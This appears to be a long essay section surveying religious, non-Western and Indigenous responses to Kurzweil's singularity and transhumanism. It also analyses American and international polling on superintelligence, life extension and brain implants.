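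In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching), Pope Leo XIV (2026) warns against building a new Tower of Babel and discusses transhumanism by name. At the launch, Cardinal Fernández (2026) quoted its central claim that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed". As evidence of that magnificence, Leo names Marie Curie and Mother Teresa and praises parents, nurses and volunteers. Colsy (2026) lists Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the speakers at the launch, so the AI industry was represented even there.

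At the same event, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) said that neither AI nor transhumanism would save people, and that human limits are part of how people learn compassion. The second claim is easier to accept about growing old than about childhood leukemia. The commission welcomes medical progress, so Catholics who agree with Rowlands still have to decide which limits medicine should not try to overcome.

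Ilia Delio (2026), a Franciscan sister, objects in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* that Leo's call to "remain" human is too small a response for the Catholic tradition. She draws on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist whose books the Vatican warned Catholics about in 1962. Teilhard thought evolution was leading all minds toward union with God, and his picture of history resembles Kurzweil's six epochs. A Christian transhumanist response, *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, is friendlier to Leo than one might expect, and credits him with making readers ask what these technologies will do for "the least among us".

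### Buddhist, Muslim and Jewish replies

Buddhists have the most to say about the mind as a pattern. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks. The pattern stays much the same while the water changes. An ancient Buddhist text, *The Questions of King Milinda*, compares a person over time to the flame of a lamp that burns all night. The flame at dawn is neither the same as the flame at dusk nor a different one. In both comparisons, there is no unchanging thing inside us.

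James Hughes, the sociologist and former Buddhist monk who reported on transhumanists' religious views, thinks his fellow transhumanists have not faced the question of what living forever would preserve if there is no lasting self. Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain and builds two perfect copies. If she is the same person as each copy, then the two copies must be one person, yet they can go on to lead different lives. Kurzweil himself says he would object if someone copied him overnight and told him in the morning that his old body was no longer needed. He therefore prefers to replace the brain gradually, though it's hard to say why the speed should matter if only the pattern counts. A Buddhist can accept that the question of who survives has no deeper answer, but then has less reason to want the copy.

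Buddhists can still accept that machines might have minds. In a discussion with scientists published in 1992, the Dalai Lama said he could not rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer. On his view, the mind would enter the computer rather than be produced by it, which differs from what Kurzweil means.

In a 2009 essay on extreme longevity, the Islamic scholar Aisha Musa reads the Quran as allowing for very long lives. Her title comes from its statement that Noah lived among his people for "a thousand years, less fifty". But the Quran is equally clear that every soul will taste death, and in one passage Satan tempts Adam with a tree of immortality. Some Muslims may also hesitate because of a saying attributed to Muhammad that God has provided a remedy for every disease except old age.

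The distinction between a long life and an endless one is useful even to people who don't share Musa's faith. Suppose medicine abolished ageing, so that everyone kept a young adult's risk of dying, roughly 1 in 1,000 each year. The average life would last about 1,000 years, close to Noah's. About 37 percent of people would reach that age, but only about 1 in 22,000 would reach 10,000. To promise more, Kurzweil has to rely on backup copies of the mind, which brings back the question of whether the copy is the same person.

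Geraci and Robinson name Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, as an influential Jewish critic of transhumanism. Her main concern is the merger of humans with machines. She calls transhumanism a secularist faith in salvation through technology, and objects that its followers are planning for biological humans to become obsolete. She has strong grounds in Judaism for defending the body. Jews carry out many commandments through physical acts such as eating, resting or binding leather straps to the arm, and in a traditional blessing they thank God that the body's openings and hollows work.

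Jewish tradition is less united about the distant future. The medieval philosopher Maimonides taught that God would raise the dead in their bodies, but that they would die again and that the final reward was for souls without bodies. He would have rejected Kurzweil's idea that engineers could bring about a life without a body, but his example makes it harder to argue that hoping for one is foreign to Judaism, or that Kurzweil must have taken the hope from Christianity.

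## How has the idea been received outside the United States and Western Europe?

Kurzweil assumes that history follows a single line of progress, that a self is a pattern of information, that intelligence comes down to computing power, and that death is a defect to repair. Writers in other parts of the world have usually accepted some of these assumptions and rejected others. A Russian librarian planned to abolish death more than a century before Kurzweil, but he despised progress. Japan's best-known believer in the singularity agrees with nearly all of Kurzweil's program, while Chinese, African and Indigenous philosophers have challenged his ideas about progress and intelligence. All of these thinkers have critics at home, and none speaks for a whole culture.

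The broadest collection of such views is *Imagining AI*, first published in 2023 and edited by Cave and Dihal. They argue that Hollywood dominates how people picture AI, although other cultures imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build them. The book's coverage is uneven, with seven of its 25 chapters on East Asia, two on sub-Saharan Africa, and one on the whole of the Middle East and North Africa. DeepMind's ethics unit helped fund the research behind the book, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *New book*, so even this effort to widen the debate depended partly on a leading AI company.

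In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analyzed 3.8 million tweets from 117 countries about the launch of ChatGPT and found that both national culture and occupation helped predict users' attitudes. People in technical jobs such as programming tended to be more positive than people who wrote for a living.

### Russia: a duty to raise the dead

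Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) worked for 25 years as a librarian in Moscow, where he taught the young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, later a pioneer of rocket science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* describes Fedorov's "common task" of using science to bring back everyone who had ever died. According to the anthropologist Bernstein (2015), in *Freeze, die, come to life*, Fedorov thought people would track down their ancestors' scattered particles, some of them in space, and put them back together. Each generation would restore its parents, back to the first humans, and other planets would provide room for them all.

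Fedorov regarded death as a kind of disease, as many transhumanists do today. He thought of the body as a machine, and wrote that if people "reassemble the machine", consciousness would return to it. But he wanted to use the original particles, whereas Kurzweil thinks only the pattern matters. Fedorov's version faces an old problem about resurrection, that the same atom may have belonged to several people. Kurzweil avoids this problem but still faces the puzzle about perfect copies.

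Kurzweil and Fedorov disagree most about progress. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, connect Fedorov's thought to the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century. Fedorov wrote that "progress is true hell", because each generation thinks itself superior to the last and benefits from the suffering of people it then forgets. Kurzweil would like to bring back his father, but Fedorov thought the living owed resurrection to everybody's ancestors and could not become immortal without them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*, he also complained that engineers improved machines and left people as vulnerable as before. He hoped that people would transform their bodies until they could fly unaided, whereas Kurzweil expects them to merge with computers.

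Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian, but his harshest critics were Christians, and some materialists liked his ideas. Scholars still disagree about his politics. Sergei Prozorov places him among the forerunners of Stalinism because Fedorov wanted to remake human life. Chepurin and Dubilet reply that Fedorov put the dead first, unlike a state that tries to perfect its living population.

In the 1970s, Russian scholars began calling the ideas of Fedorov and several later thinkers "cosmism". Dmitry Itskov, the businessman who organized the Global Future 2045 congress in New York, draws on this tradition as well as on Buddhism and Hinduism. In 2011, he launched a movement called Russia 2045, whose plan, like Kurzweil's timeline, ends in 2045.

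| Stage | Target date | Plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body A | 2020 | A robot body that a person controls through a brain-computer interface | Paralyzed people have moved robotic arms this way, but nobody has a full substitute body |
| Body B | 2025 | An artificial body that receives a person's brain at the end of life | Nobody has done this |
| Body C | 2035 | An artificial brain that receives a person's consciousness | Not yet due |
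| Body D | 2045 | A hologram, with no physical body | Not yet due |

Itskov told Bernstein that he wanted a successful transfer to shock people into seeing that they were more than biological bodies. Like Kurzweil, he believes a person can leave the body behind, but he sees what leaves as something close to a soul. This annoys other Russian transhumanists. Mikhail Batin, who runs a life-extension foundation, calls him a "crypto-Buddhist" who wants to escape from life into a computer. The cryonics company KrioRus freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them. When Bernstein wrote, it charged $10,000 for a brain and $30,000 for a whole body. The company's director doesn't believe in souls and thinks a preserved brain is enough. Itskov says he would never sign up, because nobody knows how to get consciousness back into a frozen brain.

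The Russian Orthodox Church opposes both sides. In 2013, its spokesman Vsevolod Chaplin called the appearance of "human bio-robots" the main threat to Russia and associated it with the West. Russian nationalists instead claim cosmism for themselves. The Conversation's *Russian Cosmism* describes the Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank partly funded by the presidential administration. In November 2020, the club devoted an issue of its journal to the contrast between cosmism, which it considers Russian and spiritual, and transhumanism, which it considers Western and individualist.

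The contrast is partly fair, since Fedorov did put shared duty before individual choice. But he wanted to save everyone who had ever lived, which makes him a poor fit as the prophet of one nation. Many transhumanists abroad also consider him their founding saint, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality*.

### Japan: investors, supercomputers and Shinto

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the investment company SoftBank, has probably invested more money in the idea of the singularity than anyone else in Japan. In 2016, SoftBank paid about $32 billion for the British chip designer Arm. A few months later, Son told a conference in Barcelona that within 30 years a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000, and that this was why he was hurrying to raise and invest money. In 2024, he told shareholders he had been born to bring about superintelligence. SoftBank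 has since put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI.

Son shares Kurzweil's faith in a single line of progress and his habit of treating intelligence as a quantity. His figure shows the trouble with this habit. An IQ score compares one person with the rest of the population, with an average of 100 and 15 points for each standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A score of 10,000 would be

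(10,000 − 100) ÷ 15 = 660

standard deviations above average. No group of people is large enough to give that number a meaning. Son may still be right that machines will far surpass people, but the figure adds nothing to the claim.

Motoaki Saito, a doctor who became a supercomputer designer, predicted in a 2014 book that computers performing 10¹⁸ calculations per second would lead to a "pre-singularity". They would help scientists solve energy and food problems until the necessities of life were free and nobody had to work. An American supercomputer passed that speed in 2022, but the necessities of life are still not free. His prediction also depended on farms, power stations and political decisions. Prosecutors arrested Saito in 2017 for obtaining public research subsidies by fraud, and a court later convicted him. The conviction damaged his company but has no bearing on whether his forecast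 was sound.

Joichi Ito, a Japanese entrepreneur and then director of the MIT Media Lab, rejected the singularity as a model for AI in *Resisting Reduction* (2017). He preferred the example of an ecosystem, in which many kinds of value keep one another in check, to endless exponential growth.

The following year, Ito argued in *Wired* that Japanese people fear robots less than Westerners do, partly because Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, holds that nature and objects have spirits, as people do. This explanation is popular, but the evidence for it is thin. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave a questionnaire about robots to 467 people in seven countries and found the Japanese less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans the most positive. About half the respondents came from online communities for fans of Sony's robot dog, Aibo, so the sample does not represent whole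 populations well, but the results do not support the stereotype. Articles about Shinto and robots often mention funerals for broken Aibos, but these took place at a Buddhist temple.

Japan's interest in robots also has simpler explanations. The American anthropologist Jennifer Robertson points to government policy, which promoted robots as a way to care for an aging population without admitting many immigrants. In *Imagining AI*, Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White examine the politics of cultural difference in Japanese efforts to build robots with "heart". Companies have a commercial reason to present friendly robots as part of an ancient tradition.

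Shinto would not give people a reason to believe Kurzweil, even if it did make them comfortable with robots. He expects a mind to emerge when a machine has enough computing power and the right software, while the belief that a waterfall has a spirit does not depend on computation.

### China: one path or several?

The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui disputes the assumption that technology follows the same path in every culture. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he introduced the term "cosmotechnics" for the way a people's technical activities connect their picture of the universe with their ideas about right conduct. One of his examples comes from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. The butcher Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years because he guides the blade through the gaps between the joints, while an ordinary butcher hacks at bones and needs a new knife every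 month. Ding says he cares about the Dao, the way of things, which goes beyond skill, so a sharper knife alone would not let another butcher match him.

Hui thinks the singularity belongs to a story in which all societies converge on one modern technology. He wants them to develop in different directions, each drawing on its own traditions. Madson, in *Lo-fi & Pinkscale*, uses this idea to argue for many "xngularities" instead of one singularity, and repeats Hui's statement that technology is "not anthropologically universal". In his essay, Hui deliberately pairs that statement with its opposite, that technology is universal because people everywhere use tools to extend their memories and bodies. He thinks there is truth in both.

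This makes his position more defensible, but it also limits its force against Kurzweil. Madson's example of local invention is *shanzhai* phones, cheap Chinese imitations that acquired useful new features, such as a camera app for spotting counterfeit banknotes. The features suit local needs, but a chip does the same arithmetic in Shenzhen as in California. Hui's argument therefore does not challenge the curve of computing prices. It applies better to what people build with the chips and to whether they should regard merging with machines as an advance.

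Competition is a bigger problem for Hui. A country that chose a slower or gentler kind of AI might fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons, and then face pressure to copy them. He recognizes how strongly global markets push societies toward the same products and routines. Unless governments can agree to resist that pressure, all countries may follow the same path even if others are possible.

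Hui teaches in the Netherlands. Thinkers based in China disagree with one another at least as much as with Kurzweil. Bing Song, who writes on Chinese philosophy and AI in Cave and Dihal's collection, has argued that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions make superhuman machines less alarming because they don't place humans above the rest of nature and they expect constant change. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warned in 2018 that a machine with superhuman intelligence and a will of its own could end human history, and saw no good reason to create one. In 2023, the AI researcher Zeng Yi told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Any account that attributes Chinese calm about AI to Chinese philosophy also needs to explain these warnings.

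China's AI researchers also disagree about whether intelligence comes from computing power. Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California to lead an AI institute in Beijing, compares large models to parrots, which need endless examples to repeat what they hear. He would rather build an AI that resembles a crow, whose brain weighs only a few grams but which can work out how to crack a nut using cars and traffic lights. The crow does show that nature can produce intelligence with few resources, but the comparison has been a poor forecast of what large models could do. AI systems built on them now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

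Philosophers in China have worried about the singularity, but business leaders sound much more like Kurzweil. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that human-level AI was certain to arrive and was only the start. He expected machines to learn from people, then assist them, and finally improve themselves and surpass them. Official policy has concentrated on more immediate uses. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published a month before Wu spoke, was mainly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services.

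### Africa: does intelligence belong to one person?

Kurzweil estimates the intelligence of humanity by multiplying the capacity of one brain by ten billion. Philosophers who draw on ubuntu, a southern African idea that a person is a person through other people, have reason to object to this calculation because it treats each mind as separate and leaves out what people can do only together, such as speak a language or raise a child.

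Kurzweil's own rule that a network of n people is worth n·log n can be used to allow for this. For ten billion people, the natural logarithm of n is about 23, so humanity as a network would be worth 23 times the sum of its individuals. Machines would need four or five extra doublings to match it, or about three years at the rate his formula gives for the 2040s. The objection is therefore only a minor correction to his date, and it matters more as a challenge to the idea that intelligence can be added up.

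In a 2020 paper on ubuntu and AI, the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi argued that AI researchers had inherited a Western belief that rationality makes someone a person, which colonizers had used to rank some peoples below others. If people become persons through their relationships, as ubuntu holds, a machine can't become one just by reasoning faster. Mhlambi would judge an AI system by how it affects a community's relationships, including who has been left out. A program that denies a woman a loan, for example, also affects the relatives and neighbors who depend on her.

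African philosophers disagree about how far personhood depends on community. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people achieve personhood gradually, as they take on obligations in a community, and that they can fail to achieve it. Kwame Gyekye, from Ghana, thought this gave the community too much power. He argued that individuals have reason and moral worth regardless of how their community regards them. Gyekye's view leaves more room than Menkiti's for counting a machine as a person because of its abilities, though neither man was writing about machines.

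Others doubt that ubuntu is a useful guide to modern life. In 2013, Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that it suited small, close communities and that political elites had revived it for their own purposes. Designers who say their software follows ubuntu could also be using the idea for their own purposes.

Ubuntu is only one of many African ideas. In *Imagining AI*, the South African researcher Rachel Adams starts from the *ogbanje*, a child in Igbo tradition in Nigeria who repeatedly dies and is reborn to the same mother. The Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane has written about ubuntu elsewhere, but her chapter there is about ownership. She uses the term "algorithmic colonization" for foreign companies controlling Africa's digital infrastructure and presenting this as help. Her argument doesn't depend on a particular theory of the person, because a farmer who shares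 Kurzweil's view of intelligence could still object to having no say over the system that grants loans.

### Indigenous peoples: machines as relatives

In 2019, Indigenous scholars, artists and engineers from Australia, New Zealand, North America and the Pacific met for two workshops in Hawaii, which led to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020). Several contributors live in the United States, but their intellectual traditions put them outside the usual debate. They say that there is no single Indigenous perspective and that they don't speak for their communities, so they published a mixture of essays, stories, poems, guidelines and software designs instead of a joint statement.

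One of their proposals is to treat AI as a *skabe*, or helper. They place it between the slaves of the film *Blade Runner* and the tyrant of *The Terminator*, in a relationship where people and machines care for each other. The idea builds on *Making Kin with the Machines*, an essay that Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) wrote in response to Ito. They liked his criticism of the singularity but thought he still put human well-being above everything else.

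Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist and one of the essay's four authors, challenges the assumption that a mind is information. In the Lakota tradition she describes, stones are ancestors that can speak, and people can draw out the spirits in other beings but can't create them. A computer is partly made of minerals, so anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the mines its materials came from. She doesn't ask whether a machine is intelligent enough to deserve respect, the usual starting point for arguments about machine minds. Readers who don't believe in spirits can still accept her practical point, because Kurzweil's price curve shows how many calculations a dollar buys and reflects damage to land only if somebody has to pay for it.

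At a dinner in early 2018, her co-author Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, asked a group of mostly Native friends whether they would accept AI as a relative. Most were against it, some fiercely. One wrote afterwards that AI had already developed as "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a Cree language expert, was more open. He immediately worked out the terms of address, such as *nisîmis* for an AI that was a younger brother or sister, but said he would not treat it just like his grandchild.

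The guest's objection is serious. Kinship brings obligations, and a company could profit from customers who felt obliged to its product. Pechawis shares some of this worry. He fears a rebellious superintelligence, the usual concern, less than one that faithfully serves governments and corporations with the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples.

Lewis and colleagues see "striking parallels" between the mindset of singularitarians and that of the people who colonized North America and the Pacific. They rely on Ito's brief description of singularitarians as people who think a computer can simulate anything, and don't examine Kurzweil's own arguments. The parallel is strongest where someone treats a single way of life as the next stage for everyone, but it is weaker as a description of motives, since Kurzweil expects the benefits to reach all of humanity.

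In *AI*, an essay in the position paper, the Māori scholar Whaanga is warier of the technology than Lewis and colleagues. He leaves open a colleague's question about whether AI is "the new colonizer", but fears that it will speed up the loss of languages, at least half of which may disappear this century. He wants Indigenous peoples to help write the rules.

Some participants have started to build things. During the second workshop, an all-Indigenous team spent five days on an app called Hua Kiʻi, which recognizes an object and gives its name in Hawaiian. In Australia, Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) used an Aboriginal kinship system as the framework for selection in genetic computing, a method in which a program combines promising solutions to produce new ones. They called the findings, reported in *Out of the Black Box*, encouraging. Pechawis points out that Indigenous people make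 up about 5 percent of the population in Canada and 2 percent in the United States, so even in the best case they would build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI.

AI controlled by an Indigenous nation could also be coercive. Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer who worked on Hua Kiʻi, contributed a story set in a future Hawaii that has regained its independence. Every visitor must use an AI guide, which teaches the islands' history and customs. The state penalizes people for speaking languages other than Hawaiian in most public places and uses social credit scores to keep them respectful.

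## What does the wider public say when asked?

In polls, most Americans reject large parts of the future that AI companies describe as success, such as a world without work or one run by superintelligent machines. They like many of the individual benefits, especially cures for disease, and when pollsters offer both options, they usually prefer slowing AI to stopping it. Women are more cautious than men, but most men are cautious too, so the shortage of women in the singularity debate explains little of the difference in opinion between its participants and the public. Nearly all the detailed evidence is American, and pollsters have seldom asked about Kurzweil's central idea, that humans will merge with machines.

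### When everything goes right

Polls about advanced AI usually ask about its dangers. In November 2026, the American firm Blue Rose Research instead asked just over 2,000 people, a sample meant to represent American adults, about the outcomes AI companies hope for. Teslo (2026) published the main results in *Building an unpopular world*.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
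| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20 percent welcomed a world without work, and 15 percent were unsure. Teslo calls this a rejection of AI "gone right". She thinks people sense that they would lose the leverage their labor and their place in institutions now give them, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. She may be right, but these figures don't include people's reasons.

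An earlier Blue Rose poll, reported in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, gives some idea of them. It asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Few thought it would be good to be free to pursue their own interests. The share was below 30 percent even among young people and nonvoters, the most enthusiastic groups. Respondents also preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income, so lost wages can't be their only objection. When asked who should own the robots, the largest group said every citizen should own an equal share. One reader wondered whether the pollsters had asked people what they would want if they were disabled, which is a good question because many disabled people already know what it is like to live without paid work.

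The Blue Rose results count more against the companies' visions than against Kurzweil's. He expects people to merge with machines, so someone could refuse to be ruled by AI and still share his hopes. Many respondents also seem to object to AI's power more than to its existence. Since 59 percent reject living under superintelligent AI and 45 percent want none to exist, at least 14 percent must hold the first view without the second.

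### Longer lives and brain implants

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a pause, commissioned a survey that comes closer to Kurzweil's program. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled people at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, or superintelligence, then rated possible benefits as good or bad reasons to develop each kind.

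| Possible benefit | Kind of AI | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases | Expert-level | 83% | 8% |
| Ending disease, aging and death | Superhuman | 58% | 22% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | Superhuman | 53% | 23% |
| Competing with other countries | Expert-level | 60% | 17% |
| Competing with other countries | Superhuman | 59% | 19% |

Approval was 25 points lower for ending death than for curing disease. Most of the drop probably comes from the more ambitious goal rather than the more powerful machine, because competition with other countries was on both lists and its rating hardly changed. Among respondents who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, approval fell further, from 91 to 55 percent. Still, a majority thought ending death was a good reason to build a superhuman machine, a better result for Kurzweil than anything Blue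 Rose found.

People are less keen when the question is about their own lives. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about treatments that would slow aging and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said they would decline and 38 percent would accept, though 68 percent thought most other people would accept. Two-thirds expected only wealthy people to have access. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than white adults to want the treatments, so the mostly white crowd MacFarlane saw at a life-extension festival was not representative of the people who want longer lives.

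In 2021, Pew asked about brain chips that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Thirteen percent thought the chips would be good for society, 56 percent thought they would be bad, and 78 percent would not want one. Yet 77 percent favored implants that would help paralyzed people move. The public therefore distinguishes healing from enhancement roughly as many religious thinkers do. Highly religious Americans were more likely than others to say that enhancement meddles with nature. Both surveys are older than ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed. National polls on copying a mind into a computer are even rarer.

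The public seems to expect technology to diminish human minds, rather than enlarge them as Kurzweil promises. In an Elon University poll, American adults rated AI's likely effect over the following decade on 12 human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence. They expected AI to do more harm than good to all 12.

### Never, not yet, or more slowly

By 2023, researchers had asked the public many questions about AI. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted since 2014. Yet the Future of Life Institute believed that its 2025 survey was the first large public survey specifically about AI at or beyond human level.

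Its best-known finding is that 64 percent of adults think superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 30 percent who said never and 34 percent who said only once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette counted both groups as "not bought in". But another 16 percent accepted development under current conditions, so it would also be fair to report that half the sample would accept superhuman AI on some terms.

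The Future of Life Institute has a stake in which headline people remember. It released the survey together with its call to ban superintelligence. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its director said AI developers had not asked humanity whether this was acceptable: "We did – and they think it’s unacceptable." Before answering, respondents had read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned enormous benefits as well as extreme risks, but many respondents had probably never considered the scenario it described.

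Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters a more direct question in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

The share of people who want to stop AI altogether depends on the other answers a poll offers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a question about the present pace of AI development from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research center in Chicago.

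| Poll | Interviews | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose, in Teslo | November 2026 | Whether to press a button that stops AI from advancing | 58% would press it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | One of four policies for AI companies | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at the right pace | 64% too fast, about 25% right, 8% too slowly |

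The first two results can be reconciled. Suppose the same people had answered both polls, and all 30 percent who wanted to stop AI would press the button. To reach 58 percent, another 28 points would have to come from the 47 percent who preferred slowing down. About six in ten of that group would therefore rather stop AI than let it continue at its present speed, if those were the only choices. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The 58 percent is better read as a measure of discontent than as an estimate of how many people want a permanent halt.

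### Five surveys and a friendlier question

Wording has less effect on whether opinion is mostly positive or negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the gap varied a lot. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 percent chose, and only 9 percent said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34 percent said more good.

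Roser's title slightly overstates the case, however, because a question about science can reverse the result. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35 percent that it would make life worse. Even so, 59 percent thought this use of AI would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. More detail in a question can also increase support for speeding AI up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites an older poll in which 72 percent wanted AI to slow down under two versions of a question, but the share who wanted it to speed up rose from 8 to 15 percent in the more detailed version.

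Roser left out polls that anyone can join. To show why, he cites one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3 percent agreed. One of the few polls to use the word "singularity" was also open to anyone. In Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 46 percent of 1,787 respondents said AI development must stop now, but they were readers of a science website who had chosen to vote.

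### Do the missing groups answer differently?

Women do, up to a point. They made up 55 percent of the people in the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey who were not bought in to superhuman AI, while men made up 66 percent of those who were. If women are 51 percent of adults, those shares imply the following:

| | Women | Men | A group that is 90% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not bought in | 69% | 59% | 60% |
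| Bought in | 11% | 22% | 21% |

The last column is for a hypothetical group with the same share of men as the transhumanist surveys found, whose members otherwise think like other Americans. Most would still oppose the present course. The share of men also explains little of the gap between experts and the public that Pew found in 2024, when it surveyed more than 5,000 adults and 1,000 AI experts. In those surveys, which Wiblin discusses in an interview with Pew's Eileen Yam, 56 percent of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, against 17 percent of the public. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected this. If the expert group had been split evenly between the sexes, the figure would have been about 50 percent, still about three times the public's.

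A person's reason for joining the debate seems to matter more than their sex. Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied tweets about ChatGPT's launch and found that technological optimists dominated the early discussion. The tone later became more negative, mainly because more skeptical people joined in, while early adopters largely kept their views. People who expect to gain from a technology tend to speak first, but a random poll also reaches people who might never have spoken.

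The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels in June 2026 (AIPI's *AI Crosstabs*, 2026). Forty percent of Black respondents wanted AI companies to lead in setting safety standards, compared with 20 percent of white respondents, a result that critics of the companies might not expect. The poll included only 185 Black voters, so their figure could be off by about 10 points either way, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 20. The 33 percent figure for Hispanic voters comes from 55 people and is very unreliable. Black adults also made up 24 percent of those bought in to superhuman AI in the Bryson Gillette survey, about twice their share of the population.

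Distrust of the Trump administration seems an inadequate explanation, because 94 percent of Democrats disapproved of the president, compared with 88 percent of the Black respondents, yet two-thirds of Democrats chose government standards. Age and knowledge may play a part. Bryson Gillette found that people who knew least about current AI were more often young, Black or Hispanic, and more willing to leave decisions to technology companies. Whatever the cause, the groups missing from the singularity debate don't share a single view that their absence has kept out of it.

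Income makes a smaller difference. In the Bryson Gillette survey, households earning under $50,000 ranked an immediate pause second among the policies. Among those earning over $100,000, the pause did not make the top three, and regulating AI like other software ranked first. Richer respondents were also more likely to believe that superhuman AI would arrive (74 percent, compared with 65 percent of poorer respondents).

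### Outside the United States

In 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 32 countries and found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Americans were among the more pessimistic. In Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's present effect on society mixed, while 35 percent called it negative and 10 percent positive. Ipsos's online samples in countries such as India are more urban and better educated than the population, so their optimism is weaker evidence of what the wider public thinks. Ipsos also asked about AI in general, so hopeful answers reveal little about how people view the merger of humans and AI that Kurzweil predicts.

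Opinion varies within the rich world too. In an older British survey by Public First, a ban on new AI research was the only policy tested that more people thought bad than good. Britons split almost evenly between staying at the technological frontier (39 percent) and developing AI responsibly even if China took the lead (43 percent). When American pollsters ask about slowing AI down, they rarely mention that China might take the lead. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* cautions against generalizing, since most of the surveys it found came from North America and Europe.

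### Worried, and still using it

People can answer survey questions about subjects they have never thought about. In a 1970s experiment, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. More than half of Pew's respondents in 2013 had heard nothing about living to 120 before the interviewer called. Some answers in the Bryson Gillette survey also suggest confusion. Twenty-three percent called the possible extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, and others may have misread the double negative. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few backed both. Members of a citizens' assembly have time to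 notice such conflicts, unlike people answering a ten-minute questionnaire.

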